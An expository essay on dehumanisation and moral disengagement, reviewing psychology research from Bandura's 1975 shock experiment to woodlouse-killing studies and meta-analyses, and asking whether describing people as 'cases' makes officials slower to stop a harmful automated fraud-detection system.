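# Dehumanisation and the decision to stop harmful automated systems

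## How could seeing people as less than human weaken restraint?

Dehumanisation means perceiving, describing or treating people as less than fully human. Psychologists have studied it mainly in connection with war, genocide and racism. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, included it in his theory of moral disengagement, which describes several ways ordinary people switch off self-condemnation so that they can do harm. The theory is relevant to organisations that use AI and other automated systems to choose military targets, watch populations, look for benefit fraud or moderate online posts. Staff who run such systems mostly encounter people as scores, flags and records. If Bandura was right, that could make them slower to stop a system that is doing harm. Researchers have hardly tested this directly, and most of the evidence comes from other settings.

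In an invented case, a benefits agency uses a program that scores claims for likely fraud and freezes payment on those with high scores. In a memo, the agency's auditors tell the official in charge that the program wrongly flagged 800 "cases" over the past quarter and that the contractor needs six weeks to fix the fault. She can pause the program today, narrow it to the highest scores, or leave it running until the repair. The memo lists claim numbers and sums of money, but no names and nothing about who has missed the rent. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use and has the power to stop it, and the official faces a stop decision. Would she decide differently if the auditors had written "800 families"?

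### Bandura's theory

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999), the fullest short statement of the theory, begins by explaining why people mostly behave decently. In early childhood, other people's rewards and punishments largely govern conduct. Later, people adopt their own standards, monitor what they do, compare it with those standards, and feel satisfaction or self-reproach. Bandura calls this reproach a self-sanction. A person who is about to do something cruel expects to feel bad about it, and that expectation holds her back.

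But the standards restrain a person only when something activates the self-sanction. If nothing does, she can keep her principles, behave well at home and do serious damage at work. *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (Dahl and Waltzer, 2018) describes the theory as an attempt to explain why people sometimes violate principles they still hold. Bandura grouped eight mechanisms under four points at which self-sanction can fail: how a person sees the conduct, her own part in it, its consequences, and the victim. The last column of the table below applies them to the benefits official.

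| Point | Mechanism | What the person does | What the official might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "We are protecting public money." |
| Conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm an innocent name | "These are payment holds." |
| Conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "The old manual checks made more mistakes." |
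| Agency | Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to an authority or, by extension, to a machine | "The ministry wanted this, and the model picks the claims." |
| Agency | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over so many people that nobody feels it | "Legal, audit and the contractor all signed off." |
| Consequences | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimises or disbelieves the damage | "They will get it back in the end." |
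| Victim | Dehumanisation | Strips the people harmed of human qualities | "It is 800 cases out of a million." |
| Victim | Attribution of blame | Holds the people harmed responsible | "They should have filled in the form properly." |

Some of these thoughts could be true. If the manual checks did make more mistakes, that is a good reason to keep the program. The list gives no way to tell a sound reason from a convenient one, so it is hard to apply to real officials.

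In Bandura's account, dehumanisation weakens restraint by cutting off empathy. People who see others as fellow human beings are open to their distress and feel some obligation towards them, so they find it painful to mistreat them. That pain goes away once they stop seeing them as "persons with feelings, hopes, and concerns". His own laboratory evidence was a 1975 experiment in which people gave stronger electric shocks to groups they had heard described in degrading terms. But he thought the three mechanisms that redescribe the conduct were, taken together, the most powerful, because they replace guilt with self-approval.

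He also thought the change comes slowly. His example is a prison guard whose part in executions by gas was to strap the condemned man's legs to the chair. At first the guard thought about it after he got home. Over 126 executions that wore off, and "it was just another job". Something similar could happen over time to an official who reads an error report every quarter.

### Animals, machines and minds

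Bandura's examples of dehumanising language are mostly insults, such as "savages", "worms" and "satanic fiends". Calling people "cases" is not an insult, and it might not count as dehumanisation on the older understanding of the concept. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Haslam broadened the concept to include such language by distinguishing two kinds of human qualities that people can deny in others. Some seem to set humans apart from other animals, such as reason, self-control and moral sense. Others seem central to being human whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individual will. When he and his colleagues asked people to rate personality traits on both scales, the two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively related.

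Denying the first set is animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and usually comes with disgust and contempt. Denying the second is mechanistic dehumanisation, the kind seen in the 800 cases. It treats people as objects, numbers or data, without feeling and interchangeable. It typically comes with indifference, and can occur without an enemy or a despised group. Haslam named technology and medicine as the fields where writers most often complain of it.

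The wider definition includes mechanistic dehumanisation, which is so ordinary that it may do little to weaken restraint. In three of Haslam's studies, undergraduates credited themselves with more of the central human qualities than they did the average student, but this doesn't suggest that they were about to harm that student. In another, people associated businesspeople with automata. Haslam also cites work on doctors who cope with the distress of caring for dying patients by distancing themselves in a dehumanising way. These doctors continue to treat their patients. This kind of indifference can therefore lower distress without leading to harm, and researchers have to show separately whether it weakens restraint.

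Dehumanisation can also be measured by how much mind people see in others. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) cites work by Gray, Gray and Wegner which found that people credit only human beings with the full capacity for both agency (planning and thinking) and experience (feeling, emotion and desire). Denying someone's mind means withholding either. In fraud control, calling someone a "fraudster" credits him with plenty of agency, because a fraudster schemes, but doesn't prompt anyone to consider how he feels, while calling him a "case" credits him with neither agency nor experience.

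All these measures are subtle, because respondents rate traits or emotions and the researcher infers dehumanisation from the ratings. Kteily and colleagues set out to measure blatant dehumanisation, in which people openly and consciously rate a group as less than fully human. They showed respondents the familiar drawing of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asked where various groups belonged on it. Across seven studies in three countries, the answers predicted hostile attitudes and behaviour beyond what prejudice alone predicted. The blatant ratings also grew harsher straight after the Boston Marathon bombings and the Woolwich attack in England, while the subtle measures did not change. The blatant ratings strongly predicted support for torture and retaliatory violence.

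That makes the "Ascent of Man" scale the best instrument for measuring open contempt, but a poor one for the benefits agency, because an official who thinks of claimants as rows in a table would presumably still sincerely rate them all as fully human.

### Kelman on massacres and paperwork

In 1973, Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, identified three processes while trying to explain government-sanctioned massacres. Kelman (2005) restates them in *The policy context of torture*. Authorisation relieves people of the responsibility to make their own moral choice. Routinisation lets them lose sight of the purpose of the whole task, and removes the occasions on which someone might raise a moral question. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside the community to which moral rules apply.

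In *The My Lai Massacre*, Kelman and Hamilton (1989) study the day in March 1968 when American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. They argue that it is more useful to ask what weakened people's normal inhibitions than to look to sadism or hatred, which don't explain such killing well enough. They say that to count as fully human in someone's eyes, a person needs identity and community. Identity means being seen as an individual who makes choices and is entitled to a life, and community means belonging to a network of people who care for one another. People who are seen only as members of a category can lose both in the eyes of others. Lieutenant William Calley, the only man convicted for My Lai, testified that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, and that "they were all classified the same."

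Two parts of this account apply well beyond soldiers. First, Kelman and Hamilton write that people who take part through the bureaucracy increasingly see the victims as bodies to count and enter in reports, and as figures on which their own output and promotion depend. Second, once people have taken the first step, worries that might have stopped them from joining can start to keep them involved. Someone who fears that an activity is criminal may respond by justifying it. If that holds for the benefits agency, an official whose doubts would have led her to refuse the program before launch might respond to the same doubts nine months after launch by defending it.

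Kelman and Hamilton also describe dehumanisation as self-reinforcing, since people who have already done harm need a low opinion of their victims to make sense of it. A degrading word in the record may therefore be a result of the harm. They thought victims of massacre had to lose their human status because inhibitions against killing are so strong, but the inhibition against freezing a payment is much weaker. Either a mild, mechanistic form of dehumanisation is enough to overcome it, or officials can freeze payments without dehumanising anyone.

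### Automation, distance and the middle of the hierarchy

Bandura wrote briefly about machines. In 1999 he listed automation, along with bureaucracy, urban life and frequent moving, among the conditions that lead people to deal with each other anonymously, which makes dehumanisation easier. He offered no measurements for this. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), he wrote of "faceless electronic warfare", in which computer- and laser-controlled systems cause destruction from far away. He argued more generally that people harm others more easily when they cannot see the suffering and when their actions take effect far away or much later.

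He also thought that moral control fails most easily among the intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decisions nor carry them out and face the results. The benefits official is in a similar position, because she did not write the fraud policy and never meets a claimant. An important difference is that she can switch the program off.

Near the end of his career, Bandura (2017) returned to the subject in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, which applies his mechanisms of moral disengagement to American drone strikes. He quotes a former operator who said that they were going after cell phones and not people, and he calls strikes on unidentified people who fit a behavioural pattern "death by profiling". But Bandura also notes that nearly half of drone operators reported high stress. The Air Force blamed workload, but he thought it more likely that the cameras showed them, close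 up, the people they had killed. If he was right, whether operators can see the people they harm matters much more than physical distance. The staff of a fraud office may never see claimants who live across the street.

Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, objected that Bandura had assumed a narrow American use of drones and overlooked crews in other countries who fly in recognised conflicts under humanitarian law. Bandura (2017) replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* that people can be morally engaged in a mission but disengaged from the means of carrying it out. This distinction also fits civilian deployers fairly well. An official may sincerely care about public money and, for that reason, never closely examine what the program does to claimants.

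### The chain, and four questions for real cases

Together, these accounts imply that a description such as "800 cases" changes how the official sees the people it covers. She then expects to feel less guilt if she leaves the program running, so she becomes less likely to pause it.

Any of the links could break. She may write "cases" only because the form has a box with that heading, and still picture the families clearly. The middle link, from perception to guilt, is central to the theory, but for a long time nobody measured it. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, concede that earlier laboratory work had "presumed rather than assessed" the steps between the experimental conditions and the cruelty. They gave questionnaires to 799 schoolchildren near Rome. Among the older pupils, those who accepted more excuses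 for bad conduct expected to feel less guilt (a correlation of −0.18), and pupils who expected more guilt reported less delinquency (−0.25). Both correlations are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so the study can't show what caused what. The score for excuses also combined all eight mechanisms in the theory, so the correlation with guilt is not specific to dehumanisation.

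The evidence for the last link is even less direct. Pupils who fight or steal do harm by acting, whereas the official would do harm by failing to act. Bandura did allow for this, because besides the power to refrain from cruelty he described a "proactive" morality, in which people would think less of themselves if they failed to do what was right. But he did not test it on people deciding whether to stop a running system. *Dehumanization*, by Kteily and Landry, also reviews recent accounts in which some psychologists challenge the importance of dehumanisation itself.

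In a real case, a degrading phrase in a document proves very little. Four questions help to show how much of the chain from dehumanisation to weakened restraint is present.

1. What words were used? It matters who used them, to whom, and whether they came before the harm or only afterwards, when people needed an excuse. Routine jargon is weaker evidence than a word that somebody chose.

2. Did those in charge know of the harm? If they did not, there was no expected guilt for dehumanisation to lower. Ignorance can be deliberate, however. Bandura describes officials who leave the obvious questions unasked, and quotes a US secretary of state's instruction during the Iran-Contra affair: "Just tell me what I need to know."

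3. Could they have stopped? Someone without the authority or the technical means to pause a system may be describing her position accurately when she says that the matter was out of her hands.

4. Did people who spoke differently act differently? My Lai offers a comparison of this kind. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw a terrified woman with a baby in her arms, put his aircraft in the line of fire and got the surviving villagers out. His explanation, which Bandura quotes, was that these people were looking to him for help and he could not turn his back on them. But Thompson was also outside Calley's chain of command, as Kelman and Hamilton point out, so he differed from the men on the ground in more than how he saw the villagers. At the benefits agency, the fair comparison would be between two officials with the same memo and the same powers, one of whom talks about cases and the other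 about families.

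## What have experiments and field studies of cruelty found?

In a 1975 laboratory experiment, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson gave all participants the same power to hurt a group of strangers, but varied what they heard about the strangers beforehand. This approximated a comparison that real offices seldom offer, between two officials who have the same memo and the same powers and differ only in how they see the people affected. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, reviewed the research that followed and found very few similar experiments. Most later researchers had asked people about their attitudes or compared groups that already differed.

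### The 1975 experiment

The participants were college students who believed they were helping to test whether punishment improves decision making. As supervisors, they chose how strong an electric shock to give a group of problem solvers when the group did badly. Nobody received any shocks, but the supervisors did not know that.

Before the task began, the researchers left a microphone on, apparently by accident, and the supervisors overheard them talking about the people they were about to punish. Some supervisors heard that the group was perceptive and understanding, others heard that it was "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about its character. Zimbardo (2004), in *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil*, retells the experiment with the labels "nice" and "animals", and concludes that a single word could make intelligent students treat strangers as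 if they deserved harm. The longer wording, which comes from Webber, weakens that conclusion because "rotten" is an ordinary insult, so the supervisors may simply have disliked the group.

The researchers also varied responsibility. Some supervisors decided the level of shock personally, while others decided it jointly as a team.

Supervisors gave the strongest shocks to the "animalistic" group, weaker shocks to the group that was not described, and the weakest to the "humanised" group, which they had heard praised. They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility. Teams that shared responsibility punished the "animalistic" group most harshly, while individuals who were personally responsible punished the humanised group most mildly. Neither Bandura nor Zimbardo mentions how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable these differences are.

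The supervisors' comments followed the same pattern. According to Bandura, those who were personally responsible for punishing a humanised group rarely made excuses, and all of them disapproved of using shocks. Supervisors who jointly punished a degraded group often justified the shocks and were reluctant to condemn them. Across the experiment, people who excused the punishment also gave more of it. The label therefore acted alongside a separate mechanism in Bandura's scheme, moral justification, because supervisors who had heard it also began to give reasons why the punishment was right.

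### What changed over ten trials

Each supervisor had ten opportunities to punish. Zimbardo notes that the three descriptions made no difference to the level of shock at the first opportunity. After that, the supervisors of the "animals" kept raising the level, so a gap opened and kept widening.

He takes this climb as a sign that violence reinforces itself and becomes "increasingly pleasurable", but the shock levels can't show that, because people can raise a punishment out of frustration or habit as easily as out of pleasure. One of his own earlier experiments suggests that the climb is not specific to dehumanisation either. Groups of four young women gave shocks to two other women, whom they could see and hear through a one-way mirror. Nobody called the victims animals, but in half of the groups he made the women giving the shocks anonymous by hiding their appearance and replacing their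 names with numbers. The anonymous women gave twice as much shock as the women he addressed by name, and they increased it over twenty trials for both victims, including the one they had rated as pleasant. The named women gave the pleasant victim less over time.

A second part of the 1975 research helps explain the escalation. The researchers arranged for problem solvers to improve consistently after shocks from some supervisors and usually to do worse after shocks from others. Supervisors of a humanised group stayed mild even when shocks worked and were the only tool they had, while supervisors of a degraded group increased the shocks steeply when shocks were failing. Supervisors who cared only about good answers would have kept using shocks when they helped and stopped when they didn't. Bandura thinks the supervisors of the degraded group took the failure as further proof that the group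 was at fault and therefore deserved more punishment.

The timing matters for an automated system that runs for months. A researcher who had stopped after the first trial would have reported that the descriptions made no difference, and an auditor who interviews fraud staff in the week after launch could make the same mistake. Officials also face the decision to stop the system again with every error report, so a small shift in how they see claimants has many chances to affect that decision.

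The finding about failed punishment is more worrying. Suppose the benefits program recovers little money and sets off thousands of appeals. An official who thinks of the claimants as people in difficulty would probably see the appeals as a sign that the program is faulty. An official who thinks of them as cheats might see the same appeals as more cheating, and lower the score at which payments freeze. This is an inference from electric shocks to benefit payments, and the two situations differ in at least one important way. The supervisors had to pick a level every time, so raising it took no more effort than lowering it. The official has to act to make the program harsher, but can leave it running by doing nothing.

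### Killing woodlice by name and by number

Webber wanted an experiment in which people did real harm, or believed they did, and he controlled how human the victim seemed. Harming people would have been unethical, so he asked students to kill woodlice. He fitted a tube to the side of a coffee grinder and told students it was an extermination machine. They tipped each woodlouse from a small cup into the tube and pressed a button. The tube did not lead to the blades, and the grinding noise came from bits of styrofoam. He excluded most of the students who saw through the deception from his analysis.

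| Study | Students | What he varied | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | Cups with names (Ethan, Madison, Speckles) or with the numbers 1 to 10 | 50% volunteered to kill the named woodlice, 72.5% the numbered ones |
| 2 | 35 | A leaflet about the woodlice's personalities, emotions and lifelong mates, or a neutral one | Killed on average 1.0 of 12 after the humanising leaflet, 2.0 after the neutral one |
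| 3 | 40 | Cups with names or with codes such as 1A0042 | Killed on average 2.15 of 10 named woodlice, 3.85 of 10 with codes |
| 4 | 42 | A leaflet about a primitive, "un-evolved" pest, or a neutral one | Killed ten, as instructed, and felt less guilt after the degrading leaflet |

In the first study, nobody had to kill anything, because students could earn the same course credit by doing a reading exercise. Men volunteered far more often than women, but both were less willing when the animals had names. Of the four studies, the third most resembles the benefits agency's case, because a code such as 1A0042 looks very much like a claim number. Students killed nearly twice as many woodlice with codes as with names, and those who had killed at least one with a code felt less guilty than those who had killed named ones.

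The guilt result is valuable because few researchers have measured guilt. Webber found only two earlier studies in which moral disengagement went with less guilt, one of them Bandura and colleagues' research on schoolchildren near Rome. His own third and fourth studies go further because he changed how the victims seemed and then saw guilt change. But he asked about guilt after the killing, whereas in Bandura's theory people are restrained by the guilt they expect beforehand. A student who felt fine afterwards may still have hesitated at the grinder. The first study showed no difference in guilt, perhaps because only the volunteers answered those questions, and anyone with strong qualms had already chosen the reading exercise.

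The samples are small and some of the results are fragile. The difference in the second study appeared only after Webber adjusted for how similar each student already thought insects and humans were. Even then it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did the difference in guilt in the fourth study (p = 0.054 in both cases). Webber also points out that the degrading leaflet in the fourth study described the woodlice as pests that wreck gardens, so students may have felt less guilt because the animals seemed dangerous.

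The studies give little support to the idea that names reduced killing by making the woodlice seem more human. In the first study, students who saw names did not rate the woodlice as more human than students who saw numbers did. In the third, the ratings moved slightly in that direction but did not account for the difference in killing. Moral justification did account for it statistically in both studies, as students who saw numbers agreed more with statements such as "Sometimes, exterminating insects is the right thing to do." Webber suggests that the names worked through associations that students didn't notice and so could not report. Students might also have spared a woodlouse named Madison because somebody in the laboratory had evidently cared enough to name her.

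The order of events is also unclear. Students answered the questions about justification after they had decided or after they had killed, so some may have come up with their reasons later to make sense of what they had done. A statistical analysis that treats justification as a step between the label and the killing can't rule this out.

Finally, the first and third studies had no cups without labels. People already think of woodlice as far less than human, so the names probably made them seem more human, while the numbers may not have made them seem any less so. The studies therefore support the claim that naming a victim makes people more reluctant to kill, but they don't show that turning a person into a number makes anyone less reluctant. A researcher would need to test that with human beings, because a claimant starts out with a name, a face and an address, which the agency's form then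 removes.

### Video games, friends and torture

Other experimenters did study attitudes to human beings, but they measured dehumanisation, whereas Webber had tried to control its cause directly. In an experiment by Greitemeyer and McLatchie (2011) that Webber describes, people played a video game, received unpleasant feedback from someone they took to be another participant, and could then retaliate by giving that person a poor evaluation. Those who had played a violent game gave harsher evaluations and saw the other person as less human. The difference in dehumanisation statistically accounted for the difference in harshness.

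Waytz and Epley (2012) found a similar pattern when they studied the effect of having a friend nearby. Some participants came to the laboratory alone, and others sat in the same room as a friend they had brought. The researchers showed them the faces of the terrorists responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked how acceptable it would be to torture these men, for example by waterboarding or electric shock. Participants with a friend found torture more acceptable, and their greater dehumanisation of the terrorists again accounted for the difference. If the result holds in other settings, a close and friendly team could find it easier to treat outsiders harshly, which managers who worry about isolated operators might not expect.

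Both experiments improve on the 1975 one because the researchers did not insult the victims. They changed something else, and dehumanisation rose without prompting. However, they only observed the link between dehumanisation and harm, and did not test it by manipulating dehumanisation directly. The provocation in the first experiment could have made people angry, and an angry person may both think less of someone and mark him down. The harm was also slight, since participants in the first experiment could only give an unpleasant evaluation and those in the second only gave their opinions about torture.

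### Execution teams

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) compared three groups of American prison staff: guards who carried out executions, counsellors, priests and others who supported condemned prisoners until their execution, and guards who worked with ordinary inmates and had no contact with those awaiting execution. The guards who carried out executions reported more moral disengagement, including a more dehumanised view of prisoners.

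The comparison with other guards shows that ordinary prison work, with its routines and daily friction with inmates, does not explain the difference. But the researchers compared people who already had their jobs, so, as Webber objects, their data cannot establish when the executioners began to see prisoners differently. They may have held these views before they joined and found the work bearable for that reason, or they may have developed them after the first execution as a way to live with it. The guard who strapped down condemned prisoners' legs described a gradual change of this sort, though he spoke about his feelings, not about how he saw the men.

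The same uncertainty affects much of the research on attitudes to punishment. Viki and colleagues (2012) found that people who dehumanised sex offenders more were more likely to recommend prison, to want them excluded from society and to support violence against them. In a later study, the Christians who dehumanised Muslims most were also the most willing to say they would torture Muslim prisoners of war. Here the researchers at least measured dehumanisation separately from the other mechanisms, but someone who already wants to hurt a group has a reason to think badly of it. *Back to basics*, by Zlobina, Bettinsoli and colleagues, treats dehumanisation as both a cause and a consequence of human rights violations.

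If contempt comes before the work, an agency that deploys automated systems could look for it when choosing staff. Careful recruitment would not help much if contempt grows out of the work, because decent people would acquire it on the job.

### Support for force after an attack

Unlike the prison researchers, McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) had a measurement from before the event. They were already surveying Americans about moral disengagement and the use of military force when the 11 September attacks happened, and they continued in the following weeks. Moral disengagement and support for force against Iraq and against terrorists both increased. The increase in moral disengagement accounted for the whole increase in support for force.

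That is stronger evidence than a comparison between two kinds of guard, because both attitudes changed after a known date, but it doesn't show which one changed the other. People who had watched the attacks had new reasons to support a war. Moral justification is one of the eight mechanisms, so part of what the survey recorded as disengagement may have been a sincere belief that the country had to defend itself. Supporters and opponents of the war could disagree about whether that belief was a reason for war or an excuse. Webber also cites Aquino and colleagues (2007), who found that moral disengagement was associated with less guilt and more support for aggressive policies only among people without a strong moral identity. The process may therefore be much weaker in some people than in others.

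Kteily and colleagues studied blatant dehumanisation using surveys from around the time of the Boston Marathon bombings, which usefully measured dehumanisation alone. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* reports that Americans rated Arabs nearly 16 points below Americans straight after the attack. People who dehumanised Arabs more were less supportive of Arab immigration and more supportive of American drone strikes in the region. The researchers surveyed different people before and after the bombings, so they could not track how any individual's views changed, and the link with support for drone strikes is a correlation.

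Six months later the ratings had returned to about their earlier level. The 1975 experiment found a steady climb instead, perhaps because the supervisors were repeatedly punishing the group, while most of the Americans in the surveys were going about their lives as the shock wore off. If a government starts a surveillance or targeting program in the weeks after an attack, public contempt could fade while the program is still running. The program's future would then depend on the people who operate it, who may have had more in common with the supervisors than with the people surveyed.

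### Nazi propaganda before and after July 1941

The largest claims for dehumanisation concern genocide, and until recently they rested mostly on quotations. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted words instead. They took 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from between November 1927 and April 1945, in English translation, and extracted every passage that referred to Jews, about 57,000 words in all. A computer program then calculated how many of the words in each month's text described mental states, using a dictionary of 326 terms for agency ("plan", "think") and experience ("hurt", "enjoy").

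If denying people a mind weakens moral concern for them, the researchers expected mental-state words about Jews to have become rarer in the years before the mass killing. They expected no consistent trend if such denial has little to do with mass violence. They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately in Belarus and Lithuania.

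Before that date, words for experience, meaning the capacity to feel, became rarer in the propaganda's descriptions of Jews (p = 0.032). Words for agency showed no clear trend. The propaganda had always portrayed Jews as plotters, and plotting requires agency.

After the killing began, agency words became more common, while the frequency of experience words did not change significantly. Landry and colleagues tentatively suggest that the propagandists had turned to demonisation, portraying the victims as clever and capable of planning but morally subhuman. Another explanation is possible because of the timing. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union shortly before July 1941, the campaign soon went badly, and the Nazis claimed that Jews were directing the Soviet war effort. The propagandists may have written more about Jewish planning because they needed someone to blame for the war. By then they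 also had to defend the killing, which was easier to do if they presented the victims as conspirators.

Only 58 of the study's 210 months had enough text to analyse. The researchers left out about 81% of the months before July 1941, the period that matters most for the theory, compared with 44% afterwards. With so many months missing, a few unusual documents could shift the trend. The people who wrote the propaganda were also not the men who carried out the shootings, and the researchers decline to extend their conclusions to other Germans.

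Even so, the distinction between the two kinds of words is useful to anyone reading a deployer's records. A search for language that treats people as things would have found the first phase of this propaganda but missed the second, when the writers attributed more intention to their victims than before. The equivalent in a fraud office would be a change from writing about "cases" to writing about "organised abuse". An official who changed wording in this way would be attributing more of a mind to claimants, but might be no more willing to unfreeze their payments.

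### Wrongdoing in organisations

Most deployers are organisations with aims other than hurting people, and the evidence about them comes mostly from case histories. Bandura develops one at length, about Frank Terpil, who left the Central Intelligence Agency in disgrace and became an arms dealer. Terpil sold weapons, assassination equipment and terrorist technology to dictators. He described this as meeting "consumer needs", and his firm had the bland name Intercontinental Technology. Bandura is more interested in Terpil's suppliers and associates than in Terpil himself. He argues that such a man cannot work alone and depends on reputable people in respectable businesses who each do a small part.

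Here people cause harm to earn revenue, and euphemisms and a division of labour make this much easier. Bandura collects similar euphemisms from ordinary industries, such as the nuclear industry's "energetic disassembly" for an explosion and "normal aberration" for a reactor accident. Neither phrase mentions the victims, let alone degrades them.

He also thinks the most effective employees for such an organisation feel a strong duty to their superiors and no responsibility for the effects of what they do. Officials with no sense of responsibility at all would work only when someone was watching. The benefits official fits this description rather well. She may be conscientious, answer every query from the ministry on the day it arrives, and never ask what happened to the people whose payments she froze.

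Bandura also links dehumanisation in organisations to power. He cites research by Kipnis (1974) for the claim that people who hold coercive power over others, with few safeguards, come to devalue them. If that is right, running a fraud program could itself lead staff to think less of claimants, and this effect would tend to grow the longer the program went without outside control.

Case histories can show how people in organisations talk when things go wrong, but not whether that talk caused the harm. Bandura chose an organisation that had already done something terrible and then looked for the mechanisms in it. Many harmless firms also use bland names, meet consumer needs and divide their work into small parts. To test whether the talk has an effect, a study would need to compare firms that stopped a harmful product with firms that did not.

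### Separating dehumanisation from the other seven mechanisms

It is hard to isolate the effect of dehumanisation with questionnaires, because people who accept one excuse for bad conduct tend to accept the others. Webber wrote eleven questions to measure four mechanisms of moral disengagement separately, but he could not distinguish the four in the answers of 148 students. A single general tendency fitted the answers better, as it had in earlier research with Bandura's own scale. A high moral disengagement score among guards or voters therefore does not by itself show which mechanism mattered.

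The mechanisms of moral disengagement can still vary separately. Jackson and Gaertner (2010) found that people who see society as a struggle between groups for dominance were especially apt to use dehumanisation when they supported war. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* scored each mechanism separately and had the same people respond to several situations. When the victim was mean and not likable, dehumanisation rose by about a third of a standard deviation, while blaming the victim rose by a full standard deviation. Dehumanisation was also slightly higher when classmates were laughing, or when the bully was going along with a group, than when the victim was likable. These scores describe how people excuse bullying and don't show which excuse leads anyone to bully. But they do suggest that a change in a total score could be mistaken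 for a change in dehumanisation when much of it is a change in blame.

Experiments can separate causes more clearly by changing one thing at a time. The 1975 researchers varied the description of the victims separately from the sharing of responsibility, so shared responsibility cannot explain the harsher treatment of the "animals". This is the clearest separation in any of this research, but it covers only one of the seven other mechanisms, and the supervisors who punished most harshly were also justifying themselves. Bandura mentions another 1975 experiment, by Diener and colleagues, in which people behaved much more cruelly when the researchers gave the aggressive acts a harmless name than when they called them aggression. Those words described the acts, not the victims. An agency that writes "payment holds" and "800 cases" in the same sentence is using a harmless name for what it does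 and an impersonal one for the people affected, and a reader who notices only "800 cases" may credit it with the effect of "payment holds".

This is compatible with Bandura's view that the mechanisms work together in everyday life. Webber suggests a more definite order, in which dehumanisation may first change how people see the victim, but they must also see the act as acceptable before they can do the harm. His results fit that order, but he measured justification too late to be sure of it. If he is right, an official who thinks of claimants as cases would still need a reason to leave the program running. She already has one, because the program exists to protect public money, and she would still have it if the auditors had written "800 families".

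## Is dehumanisation the cause, or is it dislike, anger or an excuse?

An official who writes "800 cases" may leave a faulty fraud program running for reasons that have little to do with dehumanisation. She may dislike the claimants, or think they are cheats who deserve to lose the money. Or she may have started calling them "cases" after the harm began, because it made the harm easier to live with. Critics of dehumanisation research have raised each of these possibilities, and psychologists on both sides have tested them. If hostility is what keeps officials from stopping such programs, an agency would achieve little by changing "cases" to "families".

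### Insults and human vices

The psychologists Harriet Over and Paul Bloom, the philosopher Kate Manne and Johannes Lang, a scholar of the Nazi camps, doubt that dehumanisation explains as much violence as people think. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) sets out these sceptics' argument before testing it. They argue that calling someone vermin degrades him only because he is human and minds it, so the speaker must know that he is human. Perpetrators also call their victims criminals and traitors, labels that apply only to humans. On this view, someone who places a group near the apes on the "Ascent of Man" scale is reporting intense dislike in a striking way.

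Over and two colleagues tested part of this argument on attitudes to criminals. They began with an earlier finding. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) reported that people wanted harsher punishment for offenders to whom they denied human traits such as refinement, rationality and warmth. But people also like these traits, so someone who says that a thief lacks warmth may be denying his humanity or may just think badly of him.

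In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) first repeated the result. One group of 100 people judged violent criminals and another 100 judged thieves, and in both groups those who saw fewer human traits in the criminals wanted harsher punishment. The researchers then recruited 260 more people and asked half of them about undesirable human traits, such as arrogance, bitterness and spite. Those who saw more spite and arrogance in a criminal wanted harsher punishment. If denying human traits makes people punitive, they should have wanted slightly milder punishment, because people think of spite as human.

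In two further experiments, 272 people read about prisoners seeking parole, and the researchers varied the prisoners' traits. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with parole averaged about 79 for prisoners with likable traits and 39 for those with unpleasant ones. Making the traits more human did not help the prisoners. In one experiment, traits that people share with other animals led to more support for parole than uniquely human ones. In the other, there was no clear difference in support between traits that people share with robots, such as calm and efficiency, and traits that robots lack, such as kindness.

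The robot comparison is one of the few tests of mechanistic dehumanisation in this dispute, and it counts against the theory. But "calm" and "efficient" describe a person's character, whereas an auditor who writes only a claim number doesn't describe the person. The parole experiments did not include a prisoner without a description. The experiments also concerned only criminals, whom people may already want to punish.

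Defenders reply that dehumanisation is a matter of degree. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* explains that someone can deny a person some human qualities while granting others. Landry and colleagues add that devout Nazis knew Jews were biologically human but thought they lacked the moral qualities of a true human being. Brennan and colleagues object that if every perceived fault makes a person less than fully human, almost any criticism becomes dehumanising, including criticism of one's own relatives. This is a good objection to inferring dehumanisation from a list of traits, but a weaker one to asking people outright how human a group is, provided that researchers can separate the answers from dislike.

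### What remains after allowing for dislike

Landry and colleagues tried to separate dehumanisation from dislike with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They collected 120 studies, covering 128,022 people, that measured support for violence along with blatant dehumanisation, dislike or both.

Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanisation, but only 0.16 with dislike. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they always rise together in proportion. At 0.35, if the answers follow a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 people with above-average dehumanisation would also have above-average support for violence, compared with 50 if there were no link. That is strong by the standards of attitude research, but many people do not fit the pattern.

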